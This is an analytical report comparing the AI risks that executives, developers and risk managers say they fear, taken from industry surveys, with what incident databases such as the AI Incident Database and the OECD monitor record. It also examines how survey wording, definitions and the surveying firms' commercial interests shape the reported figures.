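# Do practitioners' perceived AI risks match what incident records show?

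## What is being compared

People who build, buy or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems have views about what could go wrong with them, which researchers call perceived risks and collect through surveys and interviews. Incident records include database entries, court cases, audit findings and reports to regulators, all written after something has gone wrong. A firm that plans its safeguards around its staff's worries has good reason to ask how well those worries match incident records.

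Practitioners' perceived risks and incident records sometimes agree poorly. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people who build software on ready-made AI models to rate the importance of eight concerns. Irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too heavily on a system's output, ranked last, at 4.21 on a five-point scale. The researchers also sorted 874 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and near-harms, and found this kind of use in 270 of them (30.9%). The developers' top concern, bad material in the data used to adapt a model, scored 4.56 and appeared in 7.6% of the entries.

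It is harder to say whether the developers misjudged anything. A score of 4.21 is still high, and only about a third of a point separates the top of the list from the bottom. The database includes only failures that somebody noticed and submitted, and a fifth of them involve safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, which few of these developers build.

### Who counts as a practitioner

A practitioner is someone who builds, buys, deploys, manages or oversees AI at work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of practitioners.

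*A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by Thompson from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, arranges the roles as a chain. Infrastructure companies such as Microsoft Azure supply the computing. General-purpose developers such as OpenAI make the models, and specialised developers turn AI into a product for one job, such as deciding who gets a loan. Deployers put a system to use, as J.P. Morgan does with fraud detection. Then come users, such as a business that runs Copilot, and finally the customers and members of the public whom the system affects. Of these roles, the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer are especially important in law and in incident reports.

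Practitioners' positions in the AI supply chain and their seniority are likely to affect which risks they report. If a chatbot reveals customers' details to strangers, a developer may describe this as data leaking from a model, a risk manager as a breach of privacy law that carries a fine, and a chief executive as a loss of customers' trust. All three fear the same event, but a survey that lists "data leakage", "regulation" and "reputation" as separate options will count three different worries.

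Some evidence, much of it old, suggests that people's answers differ by role. *AI Ethics* (2022) surveyed 99 AI practitioners and lawmakers in twenty countries. The two groups' views correlated overall but differed significantly on particular principles. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers thought of harm mainly as physical harm or harm to people, and ignored social, emotional and system-wide effects. That description is out of date, since 13 of the 16 developers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed brought up harmful, biased or inappropriate output. Sector probably matters too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) groups the answers of its 44 survey respondents by sector, partly because people in the same sector tend to think of AI risk and harm in similar ways.

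What practitioners see at work also differs from what the public record covers. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to sort all 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to November 2025, and classed only 286 of them (22.7%) as having happened at work. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images or other content. Most arose from how people used the system but harmed someone other than the user. A manager asked "what could AI do to us?" may reasonably leave out most of those victims.

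### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely shared definitions come from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, including mental health; to the running of critical infrastructure; to human rights or legally protected rights, such as those of workers and authors; or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD counts a near miss, an event that could have led to an incident but did not, as a hazard.

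Suppose the software in a fleet of driverless taxis sometimes misreads red lights. That flaw is a hazard. If a taxi runs a red light at an empty junction, that is a near miss. If a taxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist, that is an incident, and if the cyclist dies, the OECD calls it a serious incident.

An event can count as an incident even if nobody is physically hurt. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns an automated personnel system that dismissed employees without human oversight. The OECD definition also covers misuse, financial loss to a company, and harm that occurs before a system is released to the public, such as when a developer infringes copyright while training a model.

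Sources define incidents differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database also accepts near-harms, so its totals include some events that the OECD would classify as hazards. Counts from different sources are therefore not directly comparable.

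Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, and they place AI risks under hazards. Practitioners worry about what could happen, so comparing their worries with incidents means comparing potential harm with actual harm. We should expect some disagreement from that difference alone.

Written traces of AI failures come in four main kinds:

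- Incident databases gather failures from news reports and public submissions.
- Court cases show where somebody thought an AI failure worth a legal fight.
- Audits record what an examiner found on inspecting a system or the organisation using it.
- Compulsory incident reports reach a regulator because the law requires them.

This report counts company risk disclosures, in which listed firms tell investors what might go wrong, as perceived risks. None of the four kinds of record is complete. For example, the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the incidents the monitor draws from the news are probably only a subset of those worldwide.

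### The seven domains and 24 risk types

Worries and incidents can be compared only if both are sorted under the same labels. Several studies take their labels from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue built at MIT. Its current version takes 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains, or risk types.

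| Domain | Risk types, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment or portrayal of groups; exposure to harmful or offensive content; systems that work worse for some groups than for others |
| Privacy and security | Leaking or inferring private information; weaknesses that attackers can exploit in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information given by accident; loss of a shared picture of reality |
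| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human control over decisions |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power and benefits concentrated in few hands; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human work and creativity; competitive races that lead to unsafe releases; rules and oversight that fail to keep up; environmental damage |
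| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; unreliable performance; decisions nobody can explain; the welfare and rights of AI systems themselves; harm from several AI systems interacting |

The domains overlap. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine and the patient takes it, the event involves false information, unreliable performance and overreliance, and the person labelling it decides which category it counts towards. Such combinations are not rare. Gao and colleagues, who used different labels, found unreliable output and irresponsible use together in 15.1% of the incidents they examined. Slattery and colleagues have not yet formally tested whether independent users of the scheme would sort new risks in the same way.

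The repository also doesn't estimate how likely or severe each risk is. Only 3% of the frameworks behind it mention AI welfare and 7% mention harm from interacting systems, but those figures reflect what authors chose to write about. Some of the 24 types are also hard to record as incidents. Unlike a taxi crash, a slow rise in inequality or a regulator's failure to keep up usually has no specific date or place, so a database of events will contain few entries for such risks, however serious they are.

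### Four meanings of a match

Even if practitioners and an incident record use the same labels, they could match in at least four senses. Failures might appear in the same order in both. Each failure might have the same share of both, so that one behind 30% of incidents draws 30% of the concern. Practitioners' concern might also follow the rate of each failure per unit of use, or the total harm it causes.

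These can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical bank uses one AI system to answer customers' questions and another to screen large transfers for fraud. Over a year, the first sometimes misstates a fee and the second occasionally lets a fraudulent transfer through.

| Measure over one year | Chatbot misstates a fee | Fraudulent transfer gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 990 | 10 |
| Share of incidents | 99% | 1% |
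| Times the bank used the system | 9,900,000 | 20,000 |
| Rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Loss per incident | €40 | €50,000 |
| Total loss | €39,600 | €500,000 |

The chatbot has far more incidents, but the transfer system fails five times as often per use and accounts for about 93% of the money lost. Suppose 60% of the bank's staff name the chatbot as the bigger worry and 40% name the transfer system. Their ranking matches the ranking by number of incidents, although their 60 to 40 split is much more even than the 99 to 1 split in incidents. Ranking the two systems by failure rate or total loss gives the opposite order.

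Which of the four measures to use depends on the purpose. The manager staffing the complaints desk needs the count, a customer about to send a large transfer would want the rate, and the finance director would want the total loss.

The available data often determine which comparison is possible. Counts are enough to rank risks or calculate their shares, but ratings of importance can be compared only by rank. In the developer study, one incident could carry several labels, so the shares add up to more than 150%, and only their order can be compared with that of the scores out of five.

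A rate needs a measure of exposure, meaning the amount of use behind the count, such as miles driven or questions answered. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) shows how much a denominator can matter, because the number of incidents in the news is rising but has stayed stable as a proportion of all AI-related news events. This proportion measures incidents against news coverage, which can grow faster or slower than use.

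Total harm is even harder to work out, because a lost reputation or a spell of depression has no obvious price. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a reporting form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. Submitters must give the type of harm and its severity, but they can leave out the amount of harm and how widely the system is deployed. A valid report may therefore lack the information needed to work out total harm or a rate.

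### Forecasts and records

Survey questions may also be about the coming year, while incident records cover past years. Some surveys specify no period. The developers who rated irresponsible use, for example, were judging how important it was to prevent, which is not quite a forecast.

A forecast and a record can differ without either being wrong. A disaster with a 5% chance of happening in any given year has about a 60% chance of not happening in ten years (0.95^10). A risk manager who worries about it throughout that decade will probably have no incident to point to, even though the worry was justified. The record may also be empty because people worried and took precautions. If a hospital distrusts its dosing software and has a nurse check every dose, the errors the nurse catches never become incidents.

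What the record describes also keeps changing. The AI Incident Database held 874 incidents in January 2025 and 1,256 by that November, so roughly 30% of the later total was added in under a year, though some of the additions may describe older events. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. These changes give a respondent some reason to expect next year to differ from the average of past years.

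In MIT's own material, Thompson reports the judgements of more than 270 experts on which risks would cause the most severe harm between 2025 and 2030. The top three were cyberattacks and weapons, AI with dangerous capabilities, and competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. The experts gave each a 30% to 50% chance of an outcome that was at least "severe", which on their scale starts at around a hundred deaths or $100 million in losses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative sorts the AI Incident Database by the same seven domains and finds that malicious use is the largest, with fraud, scams and targeted manipulation making up the vast majority of it. The experts were judging the worst that might happen by 2030, while the Initiative counts incidents reported so far, most of them far smaller. The large number of reported scams is therefore very weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophic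 cyberattack.

This defence works for rare, serious events and for technology that is changing fast, but much less well for frequent failures, where a year or two of decent records should be enough to show whether a worry was misplaced.

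## Surveys of executives and risk managers

Consultancies, insurers and professional bodies regularly ask executives and risk managers which AI risks worry them. Some also ask what has already gone wrong with AI at the respondents' companies. The answers allow a first comparison of respondents' worries with their experience, but only a rough one, because both are self-reported.

### What respondents say they fear

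McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) has the most detailed list of perceived risks. Between December 2025 and January 2026, McKinsey surveyed people at about 500 organisations who were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. Of the respondents, 74% named inaccuracy as a relevant risk and 72% named cybersecurity.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI data, gives the answers for all 15 risks on McKinsey's list. Regulatory compliance (63%), privacy (54%) and intellectual property infringement (51%) came next. Physical safety (7%) and political stability (4%) came last. In the previous edition, inaccuracy was at only 60%, level with privacy and behind cybersecurity and compliance. Neither edition covers China.

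For its Risk Barometer, the insurer Allianz (2026) asked 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories to choose up to three business risks of any kind, with AI as one option among many. The survey ran in October and November 2025. Cyber incidents ranked first, chosen by 42% of respondents. AI rose from tenth place a year earlier to second, with 32%, followed by business interruption with 29%.

AI had ranked between tenth and fourteenth in every edition since 2021. Allianz attributes the jump to rapid adoption and to an expectation that the risks will intensify, so the ranking is partly a forecast. The AI option was also broad. Its examples were implementation problems, legal liability and disinformation, so a company that couldn't get its AI project to work and one that feared a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice would have ticked the same box. Despite AI's high rank, 44% of the 1,084 respondents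 whom Allianz asked about their own industry thought AI brought more benefits than risks, while 19% thought the opposite.

The insurance broker Gallagher (2026) published a survey of more than 1,200 businesses in February. Errors, misinformation and "hallucinations" (fluent but false output) led the list of eleven perceived risks at 57%, followed by legal and reputational damage at 56% and privacy violations at 55%. These three results are too close to rank reliably with a sample of that size. Cyberattacks and fraud came fourth, and overreliance came fifth. Algorithmic bias was ninth, as was fairness on McKinsey's list.

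Executives' top worry can change within months. Every quarter, the research firm Gartner asks senior risk executives about "emerging" risks. Gartner (2026) reported that a low-growth economy ranked first among 367 respondents at the end of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, information integrity ranked first among 337 respondents. Gartner links this risk to the spread of AI-enabled decisions and to uncertain transparency rules. By the second quarter, the top risk among 316 respondents was the use of AI to discover cyber vulnerabilities, which had never appeared in Gartner's quarterly report before.

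Gartner counts a risk as emerging only if most organisations have not yet substantially felt its effects. A failure that became widespread would therefore leave the ranking, so we should expect Gartner's lists to differ from incident records even if its respondents judge risks well.

Professional bodies rank AI lower than the consultancies do, although they ask about it differently. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) surveyed more than 4,000 internal auditors in 131 countries for *New report reveals geopolitical uncertainty and digital disruption risks on the rise* (2025). About 73% placed cybersecurity among their organisation's top five risks. Digital disruption, a category that includes AI, reached 48%, up nine points from the year before.

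### How the question changes the ranking

Allianz's 32% and McKinsey's 74% are compatible because Allianz's respondents had to choose AI over fires, tariffs and supply-chain failures, while McKinsey's could mark any number of AI risks. The shares on McKinsey's list add up to 541%, so respondents marked an average of about 5.4 risks each. Limiting them to three would have removed more than two-fifths of those marks and might have changed the ranking.

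A risk manager can give different answers to differently worded survey questions without changing her opinions. Suppose a bank's risk manager expects AI to put small errors into reports every week and sees a slight chance of an AI-assisted attack that shuts down payments. She marks both when asked which AI risks are relevant. She includes the attack but not the errors when asked for the three biggest risks to the bank. She may name only the errors when asked what her own team is mitigating, because another department handles cybersecurity.

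Survey results also depend on the options offered. McKinsey's list omitted overreliance, so respondents who worried about it could not select it. Gallagher included it, and it ranked fifth of eleven. The omission makes McKinsey's results harder to compare with incident records, since Gao and colleagues often found irresponsible use, including overreliance, among recorded failures. Unlike a low ranking by developers, the absence of overreliance from McKinsey's results reflects the questionnaire rather than respondents' priorities.

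Firms also change how finely their surveys divide a risk. McKinsey's trust survey had a single cybersecurity option. Its general AI survey of 2026 had two, one for AI-driven social engineering (tricking people into giving access or money) and one for AI-driven exploitation of technical vulnerabilities. Respondents can mark either or both, so neither share is comparable with the earlier 72%.

### Risks named and risks mitigated

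McKinsey's trust survey also asked which risks organisations were actively mitigating. These are the ten risks that respondents most often called relevant, with the figures that Stanford HAI published:

| Risk | Relevant | Actively mitigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| Privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
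| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Organisational reputation | 37% | 29% | 8 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 |
| Misuse of resources | 27% | 18% | 9 |

Respondents ranked the risks in almost the same order whether asked which were relevant or which their organisation was working on, because the same people answered both questions about the same list. The average organisation called 5.4 risks relevant but worked on 4.2 of them.

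McKinsey describes the gap as especially pronounced for intellectual property and privacy, but in the published figures it is wider for autonomous actions and explainability. The gap on autonomous actions matters because companies are starting to use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In the same survey, 62% named security and risk concerns as an obstacle to using agents at full scale.

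A company may sensibly decide that a relevant risk is too small to spend money on, or leave it to a supplier, so a gap between the share calling a risk relevant and the share mitigating it doesn't prove neglect. The gap may also understate neglect. If a few organisations mitigate inaccuracy without calling it relevant, then more than 3% must call it relevant and do nothing about it.

Organisations' mitigation efforts do seem to change with their concerns over time. Between the two editions, the share of organisations mitigating inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%, and the share calling it relevant rose by about as much. The share working on fairness fell from 29% to 22%, and concern about fairness also fell.

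On AI risks, McKinsey's general survey asked only about mitigation. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,719 people in 97 countries, from individual staff to chief executives, who answered between 4 May and 8 June 2026. McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of world GDP. It singles out 92 "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of their company's operating profit to AI and call its value significant. They were much more likely than other respondents to report working to mitigate unauthorised or unintended actions and AI-driven exploitation of vulnerabilities.

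That difference may have little to do with how worried respondents are. The high performers were also more than three times as likely to be scaling AI agents in most parts of the business, so they have more agents to control. A company with no agents has no reason to mitigate the risks from them, and its blank answer looks the same as that of a company that is worried about those risks but has done nothing.

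Auditors report a similar mismatch between concern and action. The IIA's 2026/27 research found gaps between how high a risk ranks and how much priority auditors give it. The risks that change fastest had some of the weakest governance and the lowest audit coverage. For the European and UK edition, Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27*, 797 chief audit executives and senior auditors answered separate questions about severity, the maturity of risk management and audit coverage. Separate questions are more useful than a single ranking because they can distinguish a risk an organisation has under control from one it has ignored.

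### What respondents say has already gone wrong

Estimates of the share of companies that have had trouble with AI range from 8% to 99%. In McKinsey's trust survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, the same share as a year earlier. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), about half of respondents reported at least one negative consequence of using AI. In *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era*, from the Indian technology services company Infosys, 95% of executives had experienced a problematic incident. In *companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025), from the accounting and consulting firm EY, 99% of organisations reported financial losses from AI-related risks.

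| Survey | Who answered | When | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | About 500 organisations, through people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment | December 2025 to January 2026 | An AI incident as the OECD defines it | 8% |
| McKinsey, general survey | 1,993 people at all levels | June to July 2025 | Any negative consequence of AI use in the past year | 51% |
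| Infosys | 1,500 senior executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue | March to April 2025 | Any type of problematic AI incident in the past two years | 95% |
| EY | 975 top executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue | Summer 2025 | Financial loss from AI-related risks | 99% |

In McKinsey's surveys, inaccuracy was both the leading worry and the most common problem. Cybersecurity was nearly as common a worry, but far fewer respondents reported problems from it. In the 2025 general survey, 30% of respondents reported a negative consequence from inaccuracy and 10% reported one from cybersecurity, according to the trade publication IDM. About six months later, nearly equal shares of the trust survey's respondents called the two risks relevant.

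The different samples weaken this comparison, but sampling alone probably can't explain a threefold difference. The gap doesn't show that executives worry too much about cyberattacks, because 30% and 10% are shares of respondents and don't account for cost.

Other firms' respondents report different problems. EY's most often named non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%), while Infosys's most often named privacy violations and systemic failures (33% each). Only 14% of the trust survey's respondents called environmental impact a relevant risk, yet over half of EY's said AI had already set back their sustainability goals. Executives may well underrate AI's energy use, or EY's respondents may have reported very slight effects. The surveys' results differ too much on what has gone wrong most often to be used as the record for judging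 executives' fears.

### Why the figures run from 8% to 99%

Wording explains a good part of the spread. McKinsey produced both the 8% and the 51%, about half a year apart, so the gap between them can't come from a difference between survey firms. Under the OECD definition, an incident must involve actual harm, so a company whose analyst spends an hour correcting an invented figure in an AI-written draft has suffered a negative consequence but probably not an incident.

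Inaccuracy can't explain the whole difference, though. At least 21% of the 2025 respondents (51 minus 30) had experienced a negative consequence other than inaccuracy. Cybersecurity problems alone were reported by 10%, more than the trust survey's total for all incidents.

The low figure is more puzzling given who answered, because people who oversee AI governance should hear about more failures than the average employee does, yet they reported the fewest. Perhaps they applied the definition more strictly, or were reluctant to admit to failures in their own area. Another answer from the same survey suggests that respondents used the word "incident" inconsistently. A quarter of them credited their responsible-AI policies with reducing the number of incidents, three times the share that reported having any. Some of their organisations may have reduced incidents to zero, but many respondents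 were probably using the word more loosely when they credited their policies.

Company size can't explain most of the difference between the surveys. EY and Infosys surveyed only large companies, which run more AI systems and so have more chances to fail. But if each organisation in the trust survey had an independent 8% chance of an incident, a large company would need as much exposure as about 55 of them to reach 99% (1 − 0.92^55). The trust survey also included companies with more than $30 billion in revenue. Infosys's longer period explains little of the difference, because an 8% yearly chance becomes only about 15% over two years.

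A long checklist raises the total more. Infosys's respondents reported about 2.5 types of incident each. The most common types included privacy violations and systemic failures at 33%, inaccurate or harmful predictions and ethical violations at 32%, and lack of explainability at 30%, according to HRD's *Privacy violations top incidents related to AI, report finds*. If a list had eight types, and each applied to 32% of companies independently of the others, the average company would report 2.6 types and 95% of companies would report at least one (1 − 0.68^8). A nearly universal problem can therefore be the sum of several problems that each affect a third of companies. Such different failures also came out almost equally common, which is a little suspicious.

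EY counted a particularly broad range of problems as AI risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* reports that 52% of EY's 100 UK respondents named high energy use that affected sustainability goals. EY counts this as an AI risk that has done damage, but most incident databases would have nothing to record, because an AI system can use a lot of electricity while working as intended.

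The reported losses also warrant caution because they differ widely between surveys. EY estimates an average of $4.4 million per affected company, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK results cover the past year. Infosys found losses of about $800,000 over two years at companies above the same revenue threshold. If EY's estimate covers one year in every country, it is about eleven times Infosys's annual figure. Infosys excluded fines, reputational losses and data breach costs, which must explain some of the difference.

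Infosys also found that 39% of respondents who had suffered damage rated it "severe" or "extremely severe", which it defines as threatening the company's existence. A loss of $800,000 is less than 0.1% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company in the sample. Damage to reputation could be much larger than the direct loss, but it is hard to believe that AI nearly destroyed two in five of these companies. Infosys points out that most deployments were limited in scope, and that in many cases the impact was limited too.

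Insurance professionals, who see many companies, report fewer losses from AI. In Gallagher's 2026 survey, the first to include a sample of them, one in five said that a client had suffered a loss or made a claim because of AI in the past year. If each had 20 clients with equal and independent chances of a loss, about 1% of clients would have a loss each year. The true rate is presumably higher, because insurers never hear about many losses, particularly small or uninsured ones. But if 99% of large companies were losing money to AI in ways they would normally insure against, far more than a fifth of these professionals should have noticed.

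Definitions, checklists and company size together could plausibly explain most of the spread from 8% to 99%. Exactly how much each contributes is unknown, because no firm has put the competing questions to the same respondents. The 8% is the best guide to harm that an organisation's own AI overseers recognise as an incident. The 51% is more informative about everyday failures. EY's 99% is of little use for comparison with perceived risk, because almost every company gave the same answer, so it can't distinguish those that should worry from the rest.

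### What the surveying firms sell

Most of these firms sell products or services to companies that worry about AI. Tinkoff and Van der Veken lead QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business. EY sells assurance and consulting, and it launched AI products for risk management in June 2025, shortly before its survey of losses. Infosys offers technical safeguards for clients' AI projects, a system that scans those projects for risks, and advice on running a responsible-AI office. Allianz sells insurance and risk consulting, and its respondents include its own customers, underwriters and claims experts. Gallagher arranges insurance and advises on risk. Gartner sells research and reserves its fuller quarterly report for clients.

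A firm with something to sell can influence a survey without falsifying any answers, because it decides which risks to list, what counts as a loss and which number to put in the headline. Infosys, for example, graded companies against its own benchmark, classed 83% of them as beginners and recommended the kind of platform and office it helps clients build. Firms with services to sell don't always publish alarming numbers, though. McKinsey published the 8% figure despite having much the same incentive as EY.

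The interest matters more when firms claim that good governance reduces losses. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that companies with defined responsible-AI principles experienced 30% fewer risks than those without. In McKinsey's 2025 data, however, high performers reported more negative consequences than their peers. Alexander Sukharevsky, a senior partner at McKinsey, told IT Brief UK that these companies probably use AI in critical work that needs sensitive monitoring.

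Infosys found that its 25 "leaders" had 39% lower losses, but that companies with more than 25 people on their responsible-AI teams had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. Infosys suggests that large teams oversee more projects and detect more problems. If so, a company may report more incidents when it first starts to monitor its AI properly, and a company that reports few may not be checking for them. None of these correlations shows whether buying better controls prevents harm.

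Professional bodies such as the IIA have a different stake because their members benefit when boards order more audits. This gives the IIA a reason to report that auditors pay too little attention to fast-changing risks. But that reason doesn't depend on selling an AI product, and the finding agrees with the gap in McKinsey's data.

### Do executives know which controls work?

In Gallagher's survey, 93% of businesses said they understood AI risks "quite well" or "very well", up from 77% in 2024. EY tested related knowledge by asking the 975 executives it surveyed to match appropriate controls to five AI-related risks, and only 12% got all five right.

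EY's press release words this result loosely, but 12% is the share of executives who answered all five questions correctly, not the share of answers that were correct. The share of correct answers could be anywhere from 12%, if everyone else got every question wrong, to 82%, if everyone else missed only one. It would be about 65% if each executive had the same chance of answering each question correctly and the five answers were independent (0.65^5 ≈ 0.12).

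Scores varied by job. About a quarter of chief information and technology officers got everything right, compared with 15% of chief AI and digital officers, 6% of chief executives and chief operating officers, and 3% of chief marketing officers. EY highlights the chief risk officers, who are ultimately responsible for AI risks. Only 11% of them got everything right, one point below the average, but with 975 respondents spread over ten or eleven roles, that difference is too small to be meaningful. The gap between technology chiefs and chief executives is more convincing, though on the same simple assumption it means they got roughly 76% and 57% of individual answers right, respectively.

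In an earlier round of the survey, EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025), chief executives nevertheless worried more about AI risks than their senior colleagues did. Top executives as a group were on average half as worried as consumers about whether companies follow responsible-AI principles. Concern evidently doesn't rise with technical knowledge, and a chief executive who is right to worry may still pay for the wrong safeguard.

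EY decided which answers were correct, and other specialists might accept different controls for the same risk. Companies that had lost more than $10 million reported having, on average, 4.5 of the 10 controls EY considers correct, compared with 6.4 for companies that had lost $1 million or less. This gives some support to EY's choice of correct answers, but the same executives reported both their companies' losses and their controls.

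### A forecast checked against the outcome

Survey firms rarely check whether their respondents' predictions came true. McKinsey has done so for one prediction, AI's effect on the number of employees. In mid-2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their total workforce over the following year. Tinkoff and colleagues found that in mid-2026 only 14% reported that AI had contributed to a reduction.

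The two samples were mostly different people, which could have produced a false gap, but McKinsey found the same pattern among the 552 respondents who answered in both years. The second survey took place about ten or eleven months after the first, so some cuts may have come too late to be counted, but a month or two is unlikely to account for more than half of the expected reductions.

Respondents also overestimated growth. In 2025, 13% expected AI to increase their workforce, and a year later 8% reported an increase. Only 43% had predicted little or no change, but two-thirds reported it. Respondents seem to have overestimated how quickly AI would change their organisations in either direction, rather than simply being too pessimistic.

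Job cuts are not AI incidents, and many executives would regard them as a benefit. In the trust survey, only 16% called worker displacement a relevant risk. The check is still informative about forecasts in general, because executives can easily count their workforce and largely control its size. They know much less about whether a stranger will attack their company's AI system next year, so there is little reason to expect that forecast to be better.

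Despite the missed forecast, the share of respondents who expected AI to reduce their workforce over the coming year rose from 2025 to 2026, when it reached 39%. In Gallagher's survey, 59% of businesses said they had already reduced their workforce or planned to. That figure is higher, but the question combined completed cuts with planned ones that might never happen.

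## What incident databases record

In most surveys of executives, the same people report both their worries and what has gone wrong. Incident databases provide a separate account, which editors or software compile from news articles, court filings and official notices. But each database has its own rules about what counts as an incident, and these rules affect how closely its contents can match what practitioners fear.

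### From an event to an entry

Suppose a driverless taxi blocks an ambulance and a local newspaper reports it. A reader can submit the article to the AI Incident Database, where it becomes a "report". A human editor then decides whether the report belongs to an existing incident, deserves a new incident number or falls outside the database's scope. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to answer:

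- Is there a specific event, rather than a general risk or trend?
- Is an AI system identifiable, even if nobody knows the exact model?
- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Third, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If so, the incident fails this test. The AI doesn't have to be the main cause. The taxi incident passes, but one in which a company's AI project exposes employees' records through faulty access controls does not, because the AI played no part in the exposure.

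If the event qualifies, the editor writes a title and a short description, dates the event, and names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the system and the people it harmed. If a regulator later investigates the taxi, the editor adds the official notice to the same incident as a second report, and the database still counts one incident. The entry records what sources allege, and the editors don't rule on whether it is true. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, treats some uncertainty about incidents as unavoidable.

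A near miss qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't qualify, because the robot's own safeguard worked.

Editors also normally leave out service outages, errors caught in a private draft, and demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited. These exclusions affect any comparison with perceived risks, because inaccuracy and cybersecurity were the top two worries in McKinsey's trust survey. If an analyst spots an invented figure before a report goes out, the company has had the kind of failure its executives worry about, but the database would have no entry for it even if the story became public.

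The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on people to submit and review its entries. Li and colleagues report that it defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A scandal over an AI product could presumably meet that definition even if it had no identifiable victim.

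The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models for the work that editors do elsewhere. OECD staff and their partners have run the following process daily since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into events. It passes on those tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
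2. A small language model filters out events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles about the taxi describe only a potential danger, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a summary and adds details such as country, industry and severity, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
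5. Software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. The regulator's notice about the taxi could therefore be recorded as a second incident in the monitor, although it would not add to the AI Incident Database's count.

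### Totals and trend

The first compilers of the AI Incident Database ran keyword searches on Google and opened promising links from the top three pages of results, according to the database's page on its history. By May 2023, the database had reached 500 incidents, drawn from more than 2,500 reports (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023, *Editor's Story*). It had 1,256 incidents by November 2025.

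The yearly number of recorded incidents stayed below 100 until 2022. Stanford HAI reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. These totals can still change, because editors add incidents from previous years as they learn of them.

The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025, and its six-month average was 326 a month. The OECD's description of the monitor gives two different daily rates for incidents and hazards combined, about 10 and about 30. The lower rate is probably out of date, because January's incidents alone averaged 14 a day.

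The available total for AIAAIC is a count of reports. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4,500 reports from AIAAIC and 5,000 from the AI Incident Database. They trained their software on a combined set of more than 2,000 incidents from the two databases.

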